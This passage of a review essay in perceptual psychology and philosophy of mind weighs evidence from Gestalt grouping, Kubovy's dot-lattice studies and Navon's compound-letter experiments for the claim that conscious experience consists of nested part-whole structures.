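# Global precedence, perceptual grouping and scene perception as evidence that experience is made of nested wholes

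## What nested experience means and how behavior could be evidence for it

Nested experience is the idea that what a person is conscious of at any moment consists of wholes inside larger wholes. Someone standing in a kitchen doorway sees a handle as part of a cup. The cup is on a table, and the table is part of the kitchen. The person seems to experience all these levels at once. On this view, the cup is a nested whole, a unit of experience that has parts and is itself part of a larger unit.

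Psychologists have studied the perception of parts and wholes for about a century, at first mostly by asking people what they saw and later by timing their responses. Philosophers of mind also describe consciousness in terms of parts and wholes, and Thomas Metzinger counts this structure among the conditions that a conscious representation has to meet. Whether these measurements support Metzinger's condition depends on what it requires and on how much we can learn about experience from key presses.

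### Elements and wholes in perception

The disagreement is older than most of the experiments. Ruth Kimchi (2015), in *The perception of hierarchical structure*, traces it to two schools of psychology. The Structuralists, who came out of British Empiricism, held that perception starts with elementary, unrelated local sensations, which become associated when they occur close together in space or time. On this view, seeing the cup would mean having many small sensations of whiteness, shadow and curvature and taking them together out of habit.

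The Gestalt psychologists, among them Max Wertheimer and Wolfgang Köhler, rejected both sensory atoms and association. They held that a sensory whole differs in quality from anything one could predict by considering its parts singly. More radically, they held that the quality of a part depends on the whole around it. This implies that we see a curve of china as a handle from the start, rather than first seeing a neutral curve and then interpreting it, and that the same curve would look different from the start in a different whole. Köhler applied this even to shape. Kimchi and Palmer (1982) quote him denying that there is any real shape before vision has marked something off as a whole.

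Kimchi and Palmer found that many models of their own day still shared the basic Structuralist approach. Donald Broadbent and David Navon had proposed in 1977 that perception runs the other way, from global structure to local detail. Navon's experiments with large letters made of small ones became the usual test of this hypothesis, called global precedence. Kimchi (1992) asks whether the overall structure is processed first and determines how the components are processed, or whether the perceiver registers the components first and then synthesizes them. She introduces the question with a dialogue from Italo Calvino in which Marco Polo describes a bridge stone by stone, Kublai Khan objects that only the arch matters to him, and Polo replies that without stones there is no arch.

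Polo's reply fits nesting better than it fits either school. Processing order concerns which level the visual system works out first, whereas nesting concerns whether the final percept contains both levels and how they are related. One perceiver might start from the kitchen and another from the handle, and both could arrive at the same percept. A third might perceive the kitchen at once and never perceive the handle. So even if global precedence always held, it would not be enough to show that perception is nested.

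In 1977, the psychologist Stephen Palmer described visual objects as a "multi-level hierarchical structure of parts and wholes". Kimchi gives the example of the human body, which has a head, arms and legs, while the head in turn has eyes and a nose. Scenes can be described the same way, as networks of subscenes linked by their spatial relations, so the hierarchy can run from a handle to a cup, a table and a kitchen. Such a hierarchy shows which parts belong to which wholes, but not whether the levels affect one another or whether the perceiver is conscious of any of them.

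### Convolved holism and the four marks of nesting

Metzinger calls the nested structure of experience convolved holism, meaning that the contents of conscious experience form wholes enclosed in larger wholes. His book *Being No One* (2003) sets out ten constraints on conscious representation, and Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, discusses six of them, the fourth of which is convolved holism. The first three require that a content belong to a single model of the world that many capacities can draw on, that it appear as happening now, and that the subject be unable to attend to the earlier processing that produced it. Together they yield what he calls minimal consciousness, the bare presence of a world. Such a world would have no internal structure, and Metzinger suspects that no actual creature lives in one. Convolved holism adds parts to this world, so that it contains scenes that divide into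 objects.

This ordering matters when the idea is used as a test. The nested-holism requirement is that a candidate for consciousness must satisfy convolved holism. In Metzinger's scheme, this is more than the minimum, because the concepts allow that a system that failed the requirement could still have a world without parts.

Metzinger takes the idea of nestedness from the biologist Stanley Salthe, who calls a hierarchical system nested when its larger entities enclose smaller ones. The perceived object is Metzinger's first example of an experienced whole, and the lowest level at which features combine into one. His other examples are the conscious self, complex scenes such as a landscape or a social occasion with its sounds and smells, and the brief union of subject and object that he calls the "self in the act of knowing", as when the person in the doorway is aware of herself looking at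 the cup. These wholes do not form a single series of levels, because the self is not the level above the object, and the experience of a self looking at a cup includes both. Experiments on visual perception mostly deal with objects and scenes, so they can support only part of Metzinger's idea.

In Metzinger's account, these units are wholes because nobody can adequately describe the distinguishable aspects of an experience as isolated members of a set. "There are no decontextualized atoms," he writes. The aspects are parts of the experience, and ultimately of one global whole. This puts him on the Gestalt side of the old dispute. On a stronger position, which *Experiences and their Parts* (2014) calls the Holistic view, experience is a unified field whose parts are merely modifications of it and owe their existence to it. The same work points out that people who reject this view need not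 think of experience as made of building blocks, because that metaphor combines several theses that one can reject separately. Convolved holism does not obviously require the Holistic view, since Metzinger also insists that the lower-level contents keep their own structure.

Four features of nesting in Metzinger's account can help assess the evidence. The list is an interpretation, since Metzinger gives none himself, and another reader might divide the same passages differently.

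- Enclosed levels. Smaller units lie within larger ones, as the handle does within the cup. This comes straight from the definition of nestedness.
- Mutual dependence between levels. Metzinger writes that features, objects and global aspects of a scene influence each other. The cup makes the curve of china a handle, and the handle helps to make the china a cup and not a small vase.
- Parts preserved within the whole. Whatever mechanism in the brain integrates contents must not let them interfere with, or delete, one another. Metzinger's example of integration gone wrong is the uniform synchrony of epilepsy or deep sleep, states in which conscious experience is typically absent.
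- Reorganization of the whole after a local change. Because everything in the world-model affects everything else, Metzinger argues, the system can in principle update the model in one step, and a local change can bring about a global one. A small flame at the corner of the newspaper turns a breakfast scene into a fire.

These features come from different levels of his theory, which describes each constraint at several levels, from what experience is like down to what neurons do. Enclosure and the denial of isolated atoms, which is close to mutual dependence, belong to the description of experience. But the passages on mutual influence and one-step updating concern representation and computation, and the passage on preserved parts concerns neural integration. Experimenters can work with features of this sort because they affect performance. For the same reason, a system could show most of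 them in its processing while it remained an open question whether it had experience.

Experiments also could not confirm the literal claim that everything affects everything else. A typical study varies two levels of one figure and measures whether a change at one level affects the other. A positive result is evidence only of dependence between those two levels under those conditions.

### Wiese's regularities

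Wanja Wiese, a former student of Metzinger's, gives a second account of the idea and names convolved holism as an important precursor. In *Experienced Wholeness*, Wiese (2017) argues that the concept of the unity of consciousness has two requirements: unity should make a difference to what experience is like, and it should cover everything a person experiences at a time. He doubts that any plausible account can meet both in full, so he relaxes the second. A person can then experience many connections at once, which differ in strength and each cover only part of the experience. A group of objects is an experienced whole, but a weaker one than each object in it.

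Regularities hold these wholes together. Wiese defines a connecting regularity as a random variable that predicts several other variables at once. How well it predicts them determines the experienced degree of wholeness, though attention also has some influence. In the kitchen example, let *R* be the motion of the cup, and let *X* and *Y* be the positions of its handle and rim a moment later. *R* predicts both *X* and *Y* very well, so the handle and rim belong to a strong whole. The table's position also helps predict where the cup and the newspaper are, but less well, since somebody may pick up either of them, so the cup, newspaper and table form a looser whole. Regularities that connect features make objects, and further regularities connect objects and events over larger stretches of space and time, creating a hierarchy of experienced wholes.

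Wiese's version is easier to relate to experiments than Metzinger's because it allows for degrees of unity and doesn't require a single whole that contains everything else. Experiments might show, for example, that people perceive an object as strongly unified and the group around it as weakly unified. We should expect that result if Wiese is right, but it would be hard to reconcile with an all-or-nothing holism.

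### Stimulus, representation and experience

When people say that perception is hierarchical, they can easily confuse three claims. The stimulus claim is that the thing perceived has parts within wholes. The representation claim is that the visual system represents it that way. The experience claim is that the perceiver's conscious experience also has that structure. Convolved holism is an experience claim.

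Even the claim that the stimulus is nested needs care. A compound figure, such as a large H built from small S's, has two levels of geometry, but Kimchi points out that the small letters are not parts of the large letter in the ordinary sense. The parts of an H are its two uprights and its crossbar, and they would be the same if the small letters were replaced with something else.

A hierarchy in the stimulus does not guarantee a matching one in the perceiver. Kimchi and Palmer (1985), in *Separability and Integrality of Global and Local Levels of Hierarchical Patterns*, showed twelve people squares and rectangles made of smaller squares or bars. Some patterns had three to seven large elements, and others had fifteen to eighty-five small ones. The participants sorted them as fast as they could, by overall form in some sessions and by texture in others. The irrelevant dimension stayed constant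 in one condition, changed in step with the relevant one in another, and varied independently in a third. If people can attend to form alone, they should sort by form equally fast in all three conditions.

With the few-element patterns, responses were 12 milliseconds faster on average when form and texture changed together, and 20 milliseconds slower when they varied independently. The many-element patterns showed no reliable gain or loss. Although every pattern had two geometrical levels, the elements behaved like parts of the figure in the few-element patterns and more like its color in the many-element ones. This changed with the instructions. When people sorted many-element patterns by the *shape* of the large figure or of its elements, they could no longer ignore the other level. So how the levels are related for the perceiver depends on the size and number of the elements and on what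 the perceiver is trying to do, and an experimenter cannot determine it from the drawing alone.

Behavior is good evidence for or against the representation claim, and each mark of nesting has a behavioral sign. If a conflicting large letter slows people down when they name the small ones, the global level affects the local one. If people can still pick out a single element after the large figure has formed, the parts have survived. And if moving one dot changes which of the other dots seem to belong together, a local change has reorganized a group.

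The experience claim is harder to reach, and a face shows why. Tanaka and Farah, in *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, reason that if a visual representation lists a portion of an object explicitly as a part, then people should find that portion relatively easier to identify on its own than if it had no such status. Imagine a volunteer who has studied a set of faces and now sees two noses, one of them from a face in the set. She picks the right one, and does so reliably. By this reasoning her success is some evidence that she represents noses as parts of faces, provided that she was not relying on something incidental such as a freckle. (A representation that is "holistic" in Tanaka and Farah's sense has no internal part structure, so it would lack the third mark. The word alone is no sign of nesting.)

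Her success does not settle what she experienced when she looked at the faces. She may have experienced each nose as a nose within a face, or she may have used information that never became conscious and felt that she was guessing. Metzinger's own theory allows for the second possibility, because it treats conscious information as only a subset of the information active in a system. Inferring her experience from her score therefore requires a further premise, for instance that the representation that guided her choice was conscious.

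Psychologists often assume a link between processing and experience without saying so. Kimchi (2003), in *Relative Dominance of Holistic and Component Properties in the Perceptual Organization*, describes two views about the order of processing. On one of them, the perceiver registers components first and then synthesizes them into "the objects of our awareness". The experiments measure the timing of processing, and that phrase adds a claim about awareness. Assuming the link is probably harmless for an alert adult looking at a clear display, but it would beg the question for stimuli that people fail to notice, or for a machine. Wiese's chapter *The Regularity Account of Phenomenal Unity* states its premise explicitly. It proposes that when the brain tracks a regularity that predicts different features, those features will be experienced as connected. This is a hypothesis about consciousness,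 and a good score on a sorting task cannot confirm it.

The reverse inference looks more promising. Green (2015), in *Structure constancy*, discusses how an object's composition can look stable while its geometry changes. A closing hand, for example, still looks like a palm with fingers. He argues that a representation that did not make part structure explicit could not underlie this kind of experience. If he is right, experiencing parts requires representing them, and behavior can count against nested experience more directly than it can count for it. If someone's responses showed no trace of part structure, on tests that would have revealed it, we would have reason to doubt that she experiences any.

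## Reports of grouping: which elements people see as belonging together

The simplest way to find out how a display looks to someone is to ask. The Gestalt psychologists drew patterns of dots and lines and asked which elements seemed to belong together. The answers are more direct evidence of experience than reaction times are, because the question is about what the person sees. But instructions or habits can influence how people turn what they saw into an answer.

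### Wertheimer's principles

Wertheimer described his principles of grouping in the 1920s, and each can be shown with a simple display. If the dots in a grid are closer together horizontally than vertically, people group them by proximity and see rows. If the dots are evenly spaced but rows of black dots alternate with rows of white ones, people group them by similarity and again see rows. When two smooth curves cross, most people see two curves passing through each other rather than two bent lines touching at their corners, though the drawing fits both descriptions. This is grouping by good continuation. According to *The role of sensory uncertainty in simple contour integration*, people join local pieces of contour when the pieces fit a smooth global structure.

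Closure groups elements that enclose a space. In a row of square brackets, people tend to see each facing pair as a frame, even if the backs of neighboring brackets are closer together. Closure is also a holistic property, since no single bracket has it. Common fate groups elements that move together. In a field of scattered dots, no group stands out until some of them start to drift in the same direction at the same speed. *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference* gives the example of birds that fly together, which people see as a flock.

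All these displays show elements inside a group, which is the simplest kind of enclosure, and they show that grouping depends on context. Two dots a centimeter apart belong to the same row if the rows are two centimeters apart, but to different columns if the rows are half a centimeter apart. With moving dots, the group might also change how an element looks. For example, a ring of dots might drift right while a dot at its center drifts right with it and also moves up. A model in *Hierarchical motion perception as causal inference* predicts that people who group the central dot with the ring will see it move relative to the ring, which here means straight up. People who don't group them should see the central dot move diagonally.

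### Uniform connectedness

Wertheimer's principles apply to dots and lines that are already separate units. Stephen Palmer and Irvin Rock proposed in 1994 that these units come from uniform connectedness, the visual system's tendency to treat a connected region with roughly uniform properties as one thing. For example, if short bars connect the first dot to the second and the third to the fourth in a row of evenly spaced dots, people see dumbbells.

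Kubovy, Holcombe and Wagemans (1998), in *On the Lawfulness of Grouping by Proximity*, summarize how the visual system organizes an image. Edge detection divides the image into connected regions, and a further process then determines which are objects and which are background. The visual system can divide the resulting units into parts or combine them into groups. For example, a white cup on a dark table would start as one region. Dividing that region would separate out the handle, and grouping it with the saucer next to it would form the cup and saucer.

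On this account, perception starts in the middle of the hierarchy, which fits neither side of the old dispute over whether atoms or wholes come first. The account also leads to several levels of perceptual units, and Singh and Hoffman (2001) likewise count both whole objects and their parts as units.

However, people may not always perceive the middle level first. Kimchi found that when a large figure consists of many small elements, people who see it briefly perceive the large figure before the individual elements. Each small element is a uniform connected region, so on Palmer and Rock's account people should have perceived it as a unit before they perceived the group.

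*The hidden structure of consciousness* proposes a more radical model, which would replace the list of grouping principles with a hierarchical division of the visual field, in which one region lies inside another and contrasts with it, as a black triangle does with its background. We could then see a figure only if another region enclosed it. But enclosure would be a weaker relation than the one Metzinger needs, because the triangle is not part of its background in the way that a handle is part of a cup.

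### Measuring proximity with dot lattices

We cannot predict from the principles alone what people will see when two of them conflict. Suppose the dots in a grid are closer together vertically, which favors columns, but each row has its own color, which favors rows. To predict whether people will see columns or rows, we would need to know how strongly each distance and each color difference affects grouping. Kubovy and colleagues report that Julian Hochberg thought the Gestalt program had failed because it could not make such predictions.

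*Grouping by Proximity and Multistability in Dot Lattices*, by Michael Kubovy and Johan Wagemans (1995), describes an experiment on grouping by proximity. It used dot lattices, which are regular grids of dots with the same spacing repeated throughout. Seven observers saw yellow dots on a blue disk for 300 milliseconds at a time. The experimenters used sixteen lattices and rotated each one at random so that vertical or horizontal alignment would not favor any grouping. After each display, the observers saw four circles, each with a line through it, and chose the line that matched the direction of the strips into which they had seen the dots grouped.

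Let *a* be the shortest distance between dots in a lattice and *b* the distance between dots in some other direction. Kubovy and Wagemans's law relates the probabilities of seeing strips in the two directions:

ln(*p*(*b*) / *p*(*a*)) = −α(*b*/*a* − 1)

The left side is the log odds of the two groupings. It is zero when the distances are equal and falls in a straight line as *b* grows relative to *a*. The constant α determines how steeply it falls, and Kubovy and colleagues give 6.6 as a representative value for their observers.

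With this value we can work out what people should see in a rectangular lattice. If *b* is 1.25 times *a*, the log odds of seeing strips along *b* rather than *a* are −6.6 × 0.25 = −1.65, so the odds are about 0.19 to 1. Each diagonal is about 1.6 times as long as *a*, and the same formula gives it odds of 0.019 to 1. The probabilities of the four groupings must sum to 1, so we divide each figure by the total, 1 + 0.19 + 0.019 + 0.019 ≈ 1.23, and get a probability of 81 percent for strips along *a*. The same calculation for two other ratios gives the rest of the table.

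| Ratio *b*/*a* | Odds of *b* against *a* | Strips along *a* | Strips along *b* | Strips along either diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 46.9% | 46.9% | 6.1% |
| 1.25 | 0.19 | 81.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| 1.50 | 0.037 | 95.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Small differences in spacing therefore have large effects. The law accounted for 92 to 99 percent of the variance in how often each observer saw strips along the shortest distance. A power function fits about as well as an exponential, so the data don't determine which curve is right.

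Kubovy and colleagues showed ten students the same dot lattices at three densities, with the nearest dots about 1, 1.5 or 2.25 degrees of visual angle apart. Grouping depended on the ratios between the distances, and the absolute distances made no detectable difference. Similarly, people hear the same melody in a new key, although all the pitches have changed, according to an article on Gestalt psychology in Scientific American (1990).

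The symmetry of the lattice hardly mattered, though a Gestalt psychologist might have expected it to. The angle between the sides of the lattice, which is closely related to its symmetry, typically explained only about 4 percent of the variance left over after distance. Still, the percept is more than a sum of attractions between dots. Kubovy and colleagues point out that people always see a lattice as a coherent set of parallel strips, never as strips that run in different directions in different parts of the lattice. The law predicts the direction of the strips on the assumption that people will see strips.

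Later studies extended the approach to other grouping principles. Berg and Kubovy (2008), in *The whole is equal to the sum of its parts*, proposed a probabilistic model of grouping by proximity and similarity. *Perceptual Grouping in Gabor Lattices* replaced the dots with small striped patches and showed that both the distance between neighboring patches and their alignment affect grouping.

The lattice studies also measured how much people's reports differ from what they see. Three of the observers were shown lattices in which one distance was by far the shortest. They could choose the direction of that distance, a wrong direction or "neither". They sometimes chose a wrong direction, especially when it was close to the right one. Nobody claims to see these lattices grouped in the wrong directions, so the answers were almost certainly mistakes in reporting. Kubovy and colleagues could correct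 for the mistakes because they knew what the observers must have seen, which experimenters don't know for most displays.

### Groups made of groups

In most lattice studies, people report a single level of grouping. We could count three levels in the display (dots within strips within the lattice), but people are asked only about the strips. In one experiment, Kubovy and colleagues tried to measure a further level by showing eighteen students "split" lattices, in which the gaps along one direction alternate between short and long, so that neighboring dots form pairs.

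In one such pattern, the gaps in the split direction alternate between 40 and 60 units, while those in the other direction are all 53. People tend to see strips running in the other direction, even though the gaps in the split direction are shorter on average, at 50 units. Across all the patterns, grouping depended on the ratio of the long gap to the gap in the other direction, which explained 92 percent of the variance. Kubovy and colleagues conclude that people first group the dots into pairs and then group the pairs by the same distance law, as if each pair were a dot.

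If so, the students saw dots within pairs within strips, a small case of nesting. But the result could also arise if a strip holds together only as well as its widest gap allows and the pairs play no role. The students chose only between two directions, so their answers cannot rule this out. Descriptions in people's own words are more informative, but they do not agree. Some people describe the pattern as columns of dot-pairs, while others describe it as pairs of columns of dots, which puts the column inside the pair rather than the pair inside the column. Either the two groups see different hierarchies, or they see the same thing and describe it differently.

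Palmer looked for hierarchy inside single figures. In 1977, he argued for what he called selective organization, in which the visual system represents some subsets of a figure's elements as parts and leaves out others. Froyen, Feldman and Singh (2015), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Grouping*, cite his finding that people have more trouble retrieving the subsets that are left out. Palmer also showed undergraduates figures made of six line segments and altered versions of them. The students judged a version more similar to the original when it kept the original's closed and connected structure.

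Cunningham (1980), in *Trees as memory representations for simple visual patterns*, used similar six-segment figures and tried to recover the hierarchy for each one. Eight students drew nineteen figures from memory, starting from a different segment each time. Cunningham assumed that segments drawn one after the other are close together in memory, and used the drawing order to fit a tree to each figure. The distances in all but one of the trees correlated with the data at more than .90. Random numbers rarely gave such a good fit.

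In a further experiment, four people learned four of these figures, each paired with a number. They then saw a number, recalled its figure, and judged whether a pair of segments belonged to it. They also rated how good or natural each pair was as a part of the figure. They recognized the parts they rated as better faster, with an average correlation of −.59 between rating and time. How good the pair looked on its own made almost no further difference. A part was therefore easy to find mainly because of its relation to the whole, which is evidence for mutual dependence as well as enclosure.

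This is better evidence for several levels than the lattices give, because people's ratings agreed with the time they took, which they did not report. But the evidence concerns memory for learned figures and comes from only four people. Nine other students rated the same four figures and drew them from memory. The trees from the two tasks were more alike than chance would predict, but they differed reliably for two of the figures.

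### A model whose output is a tree

A 1933 count found 114 principles of grouping in the Gestalt literature. Froyen and colleagues try to replace them with a single calculation. They treat an image as a mixture of objects, each of which scatters dots or edges around itself according to some rule. Grouping means working out which object produced which dots or edges.

Take four dots in a row, two on the left and two on the right, with a wide gap between the pairs. The algorithm starts with each dot in a cluster of its own. It then considers every pair of neighboring clusters and compares two hypotheses. On one hypothesis, a single object produced all the dots in both clusters. On the other, two or more objects did, divided in a way that respects any groups the algorithm has already formed. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the single object:

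*P*(one object | dots) = π*L*₁ / (π*L*₁ + (1 − π)*L*₂)

Here π is the probability of a single object before the positions of the dots are considered. *L*₁ is the probability of those positions if one object produced them all. *L*₂ is the product of the probabilities already calculated for the two clusters separately. The algorithm merges the pair of clusters with the highest result and repeats this until all the dots are in one tree.

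In the example, the algorithm would first join the two dots on one side, then the two on the other, and then the two pairs. Suppose for simplicity that π is 0.5 throughout. If the positions of the two left-hand dots are three times as probable under one object as under two, the probability that they form a single object is 0.75. If the positions of all four dots are only a quarter as probable under one object as under several, the probability of a single object at the top of the tree is 0.2. To get a single best grouping, the algorithm splits the tree where the probability falls below 0.5, which leaves the two pairs. It still builds the top level, and it can calculate a probability for the grouping at each level, so the less likely groupings remain available.

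Froyen and colleagues tested the model on existing data. For dot lattices, it predicts that grouping declines with distance much as Kubovy and Wagemans found. In another experiment, people judged whether six dots formed one smooth contour or two. Over 343 arrangements, the model's log odds explained about two thirds of the variance in the log odds of people's answers. The model also predicted, though less well, how accurately people could say where a part had been in a shape they had just seen. It still makes mistakes that people would not, such as splitting a long line of dots in two, and the current version cannot easily handle natural images.

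The model accounts for these reports with a tree, but this does not show that people experience a tree, since the algorithm would build one from any set of dots. The people who judged the six dots gave an answer about only one level, and nothing in their reports corresponded to the model's other levels. The algorithm also builds the tree from the bottom up and never revisits a merge, so a larger group cannot change the smaller groups inside it. Metzinger's mutual dependence would require influence in both directions.

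Once the model has found an object, it can predict where missing elements should be, such as the part of a circle's edge hidden behind a square. An object in the model is therefore something like Wiese's connecting regularity, which connects the parts of a whole by predicting them.

### Reversible figures

A reversible figure is an unchanging drawing that people can see in two ways, such as a square lattice of dots with five rows and five columns. When a person switches from seeing rows to seeing columns, each of the twenty-five dots becomes grouped with the other four in its column instead of the other four in its row.

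Hoffman and Richards drew a surface with circular ripples, which looks as if it consists of ring-shaped parts. When they turned the drawing upside down, the parts changed. *Salience of visual parts* (Hoffman and Singh, 1997) builds on the rule that people see a boundary between parts where a surface curves inward most sharply, which on the ripples is along the troughs. This rule explains the change if turning the drawing makes people see hills as hollows, because the old crests then become the new troughs and the boundaries move to them. Each new ring consists of half of one old ring and half of the next.

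These switches only partly fit the fourth mark of nesting, reorganization of the whole after a local change. No part keeps its old grouping, which shows that the parts depend on one another. But the switches do not show that a local change can cause this reorganization, because turning a drawing upside down changes all of it, and a spontaneous switch happens without any change in the drawing.

People's expectations also affect how often they report switches. In an earlier lattice experiment, Tadasu Oyama showed each pattern for two minutes while observers pressed one key when they saw rows and another when they saw columns. Kubovy and colleagues worry that giving people two keys may suggest that they should see changes. They cite experiments by Rock and others in which people who did not know that a figure could reverse saw it do so on only about a third of presentations. Once told about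 the reversals, people reported twenty times as many. The information may have helped them find the other organization, or it may have made them more willing to say that they had. Kubovy and Wagemans avoided the problem by showing each lattice for 300 milliseconds and asking only about the first impression, but they could not observe switches with that method.

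## Speeded identification of compound letters: Navon's experiments and their interpretation

In a speeded letter task, the answer is right or wrong, and people cannot easily fake a delay of a few hundredths of a second. An experimenter cannot similarly check whether someone who reports that a figure has reversed really saw it reverse. Navon (1977), in *Forest Before Trees*, used speeded letter tasks to test global precedence, the hypothesis that a scene is "decomposed rather than built up". If the hypothesis is right, someone looking at a crescent next to a star would first perceive a single blob, then two blobs side by side, and only then a crescent and a star.

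Navon thought it would be useful to perceive the whole before its parts. We see only a small region sharply at any moment, and the view often changes before we have taken in the details. A rough idea of the whole also narrows down what a part could be, as when we recognize a smudge as a nose because it is above a mouth.

### Why both levels use the same letters

An earlier experiment by Navon had already provided some evidence for the hypothesis. Navon briefly showed people a clock with Greek letters as hour markers and arms in sleeves as hands. Everyone identified the clock, but they did worse than chance at recognizing the details. However, clocks are so familiar that people can guess them from a few features, and nobody who recognizes a clock would guess that it has Greek letters on it. The participants may have noticed some details first and inferred the clock from them.

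Navon therefore wanted figures whose two levels, the large shape and the small ones that formed it, were equally complex, familiar and easy to recognize, so that a difference in speed could not come from one shape being simpler than the other. The levels also had to be independent, so that nobody could work out either level from the other.

Compound letters meet both conditions. Navon used an H, an S and a rectangle at each level and combined them in every possible way, so someone who had identified the large letter still knew nothing about the small ones. The small letters in a large H were arranged like the dots that formed each small H on the screen, so the H had the same shape at both levels.

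### The four experiments

The first experiment used ordinary letters to test whether seeing one letter interferes with hearing the name of another. Eight students at the University of California, San Diego, heard the name of H or S through headphones and pressed one of two keys to say which. On half the trials, an H, an S or a rectangle also flashed on a screen for 80 milliseconds, starting at most 40 milliseconds before or after the sound. The students then pressed another key to show they had seen something. How fast they responded to the sound depended reliably on whether the flashed letter matched it, and their error rates rarely exceeded 2 percent.

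In the second experiment, the flashed figures were compound letters, and the small letters were an eighth of the size of the large one. Eighteen new students took part, but two made too many errors to be included in the analysis. A large letter that conflicted with the sound slowed the others down, whereas the small letters had no reliable effect. Their size does not explain this, because in a later session a single small letter shown alone in the middle of the screen interfered with hearing about as much as a large one did.

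When Navon questioned the students afterwards, all but three said they had not noticed that the figures were made of letters. They thought the figures might have been made of dots or blocks. These answers are the paper's most direct evidence about what people experienced, but they are hard to interpret because the task required attention to the sound, and the students may have seen the small letters and forgotten them.

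In the third experiment, which most later studies have copied, there was no sound. Fourteen students saw a compound letter for 40 milliseconds in one of the four quarters of the screen, and a square of dots then covered it. In some blocks of trials they had to identify the large letter, and in others the small ones. The location varied because a person who knew where the figure would appear could have looked at a spot that held just one small letter. These are the mean times for correct responses, in milliseconds:

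| Letter to identify | Other level is a rectangle | Other level is the same letter | Other level is the conflicting letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large letter | 462 | 471 | 477 |
| Small letters | 573 | 581 | 664 |

In blocks where students had to identify the small letters, they took 664 milliseconds on average to respond when the large and small letters conflicted, as in a large H made of small S's. They took about 581 milliseconds when the letters matched, as in a large S made of small S's. This difference of 83 milliseconds is global-to-local interference. In blocks where students had to identify the large letter, they took 477 milliseconds on average when the letters conflicted, only 6 more than when they matched, and the difference was not reliable.

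Global advantage is separate from interference, and we can measure it on figures with the same letter at both levels, where no conflict slows responses. Students identified the large letter in these figures in 471 milliseconds and the small ones in 581, an advantage of 110 milliseconds. On conflicting figures the gap grew to 187 milliseconds, which is the 110 plus the 83 of interference from the large letter, minus the 6 of interference from the small ones. A study that used only conflicting figures would mix global advantage with interference.

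All fourteen students were slower to identify the small letters when the large letter conflicted with them, but only eight were slower to identify the large letter when the small letters conflicted with it. Their overall error rate was 3.3 percent, and it was hardly higher for the small letters than for the large ones.

Navon concluded that people cannot skip the global level even when they try to. But the 83 milliseconds show only that the large letter affected the students' choice of key before they pressed it. The visual system might have processed both levels at once.

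In the fourth experiment, sixteen students compared two patterns and said whether they were identical. Each pattern had three clusters of three squares. The squares in each cluster formed a small triangle pointing up, down, left or right, and the three clusters formed a larger triangle that also pointed in one of these directions. The large triangle differed between the two patterns on a quarter of trials, and the small triangles differed on another quarter. Navon adjusted each person's exposure time to keep accuracy between 70 and 80 percent. The times ranged from 48 to 100 milliseconds when the patterns appeared one after the other, and from 100 to 300 milliseconds when they appeared together.

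Students noticed 88 percent of global differences and 72 percent of local ones when the patterns appeared one after the other, and 80 and 54 percent when they appeared together. Fifteen of the sixteen students did better with global differences. Again, the clusters' small size does not explain the result, because students compared single clusters shown alone more accurately than they compared the large triangles. A local difference also changed all three clusters at once, which should have made it easier to notice.

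This result is better evidence for global precedence than the third experiment, since the students needed both levels and could not ignore the small triangles. The response times are less clear. Students responded to global differences about 190 milliseconds faster when the patterns appeared in sequence, but only 30 milliseconds faster when they appeared together, and the smaller difference was not reliable.

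### When the advantage weakens or reverses

Kimchi (1992), in *Primacy of Wholistic Processing and Global/Local Paradigm*, distinguishes global advantage, an experimental finding, from global precedence, one explanation of it. Her review covers many displays in which the advantage is weaker or reversed, and nearly all of these cases have exceptions.

One factor is the size of the whole figure. Kinchla and Wolfe had people search for a letter that could appear at either level, in figures between 4.8 and 22.1 degrees of visual angle. People found the large letter faster than the small ones when the figure was smaller than about 7 degrees (6 centimeters seen from half a meter away), and the reverse was true for larger figures. Another study found this switch at about 10 degrees. Navon's compound letters were about 3 to 5 degrees tall, well below both limits.

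However, a very large H extends into the region where we see poorly, while some of the small letters are where we are looking. Navon and Norman removed this difference in 1983 by using large C's and O's with all their elements around the edge. They found a global advantage at both 2 and 17.25 degrees, so the advantage may depend on how far each level is from the center of vision rather than on the size of the figure.

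Location has a similar effect. Some experimenters found a global advantage only when the figures appeared away from the center of vision. Lamb and Robertson found that people identified small letters faster when the figure always appeared in the center than when its location was uncertain. But others, including Miller, found a global advantage even when people knew where to look.

Longer exposure can also reduce the asymmetry. Paquet and Merikle showed compound letters for 10, 40 or 100 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds, the large letter interfered with the small ones, but they did not interfere with it. At the longer exposures, each level interfered with the other, though people still identified the large letter faster. Other studies found one-way interference at longer exposures too.

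These conditions all make the small letters easier to see, while others make the large letter harder to recognize. Martin kept the size of the large letter constant but used fewer small letters with wider gaps between them. People then identified the small letters faster, but Kimchi points out that spacing them out also makes a large letter such as H less well formed.

Yovel, Yovel and Levy (2001), in *Hemispheric Asymmetries for Global and Local Visual Perception*, used this effect to produce letters that were about equally easy to identify at both levels. The large letters in their experiments were 3.9 degrees tall in both the usual and the balanced version. The usual H was made of seventeen small letters, each 0.3 degrees tall, and the balanced H of eleven, each 0.5 degrees tall. This modest change in the drawing was enough to remove the advantage.

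Distorting the small letters makes people respond faster to the large one, and distorting the large letter has the opposite effect. In her 2015 chapter, Kimchi adds that a global advantage is less likely when the small forms are more meaningful than the large one. Attention also plays a part, as Ward found that people identified a letter faster if they had just responded to the same level of the previous figure.

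Kimchi nevertheless concludes that when other things are equal, people show a global advantage up to the limits of what they can see. None of the factors was necessary or sufficient for it, and some studies found it even when people identified the two levels equally fast in a baseline condition. The psychologist James Pomerantz was less confident. He thought that there was ample evidence of both global and local precedence, and that no general theory could predict which would occur.

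### Where the advantage comes from

According to Enns and Kingstone (1995), most of the debate had by then moved to the mechanisms behind an advantage for the global or the local level. Some theories attribute the advantage to early sensory processing of coarse and fine detail, and others to attention or the choice of a response. Kimchi and others have proposed that it comes from the early processes that group elements.

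The sensory theory relies on spatial frequency, which is how finely light and dark alternate across an image. Blurring a compound letter removes the high frequencies, so the small letters disappear, but we can still recognize the large one. If the visual system processes low frequencies faster, people will identify the large letter first even without a special mechanism for wholes.

Several findings support this theory. Shulman and colleagues had people look at patterns of a single spatial frequency, which temporarily reduces sensitivity to that frequency. Performance on the global task suffered most after people viewed lower frequencies, and performance on the local task suffered most after they viewed higher ones. In their experiment with C's and O's, Navon and Norman also compared each level with a small character shown alone. People responded faster to the large character than to the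 one shown alone, but they responded no more slowly to the small characters within a figure than to the one shown alone.

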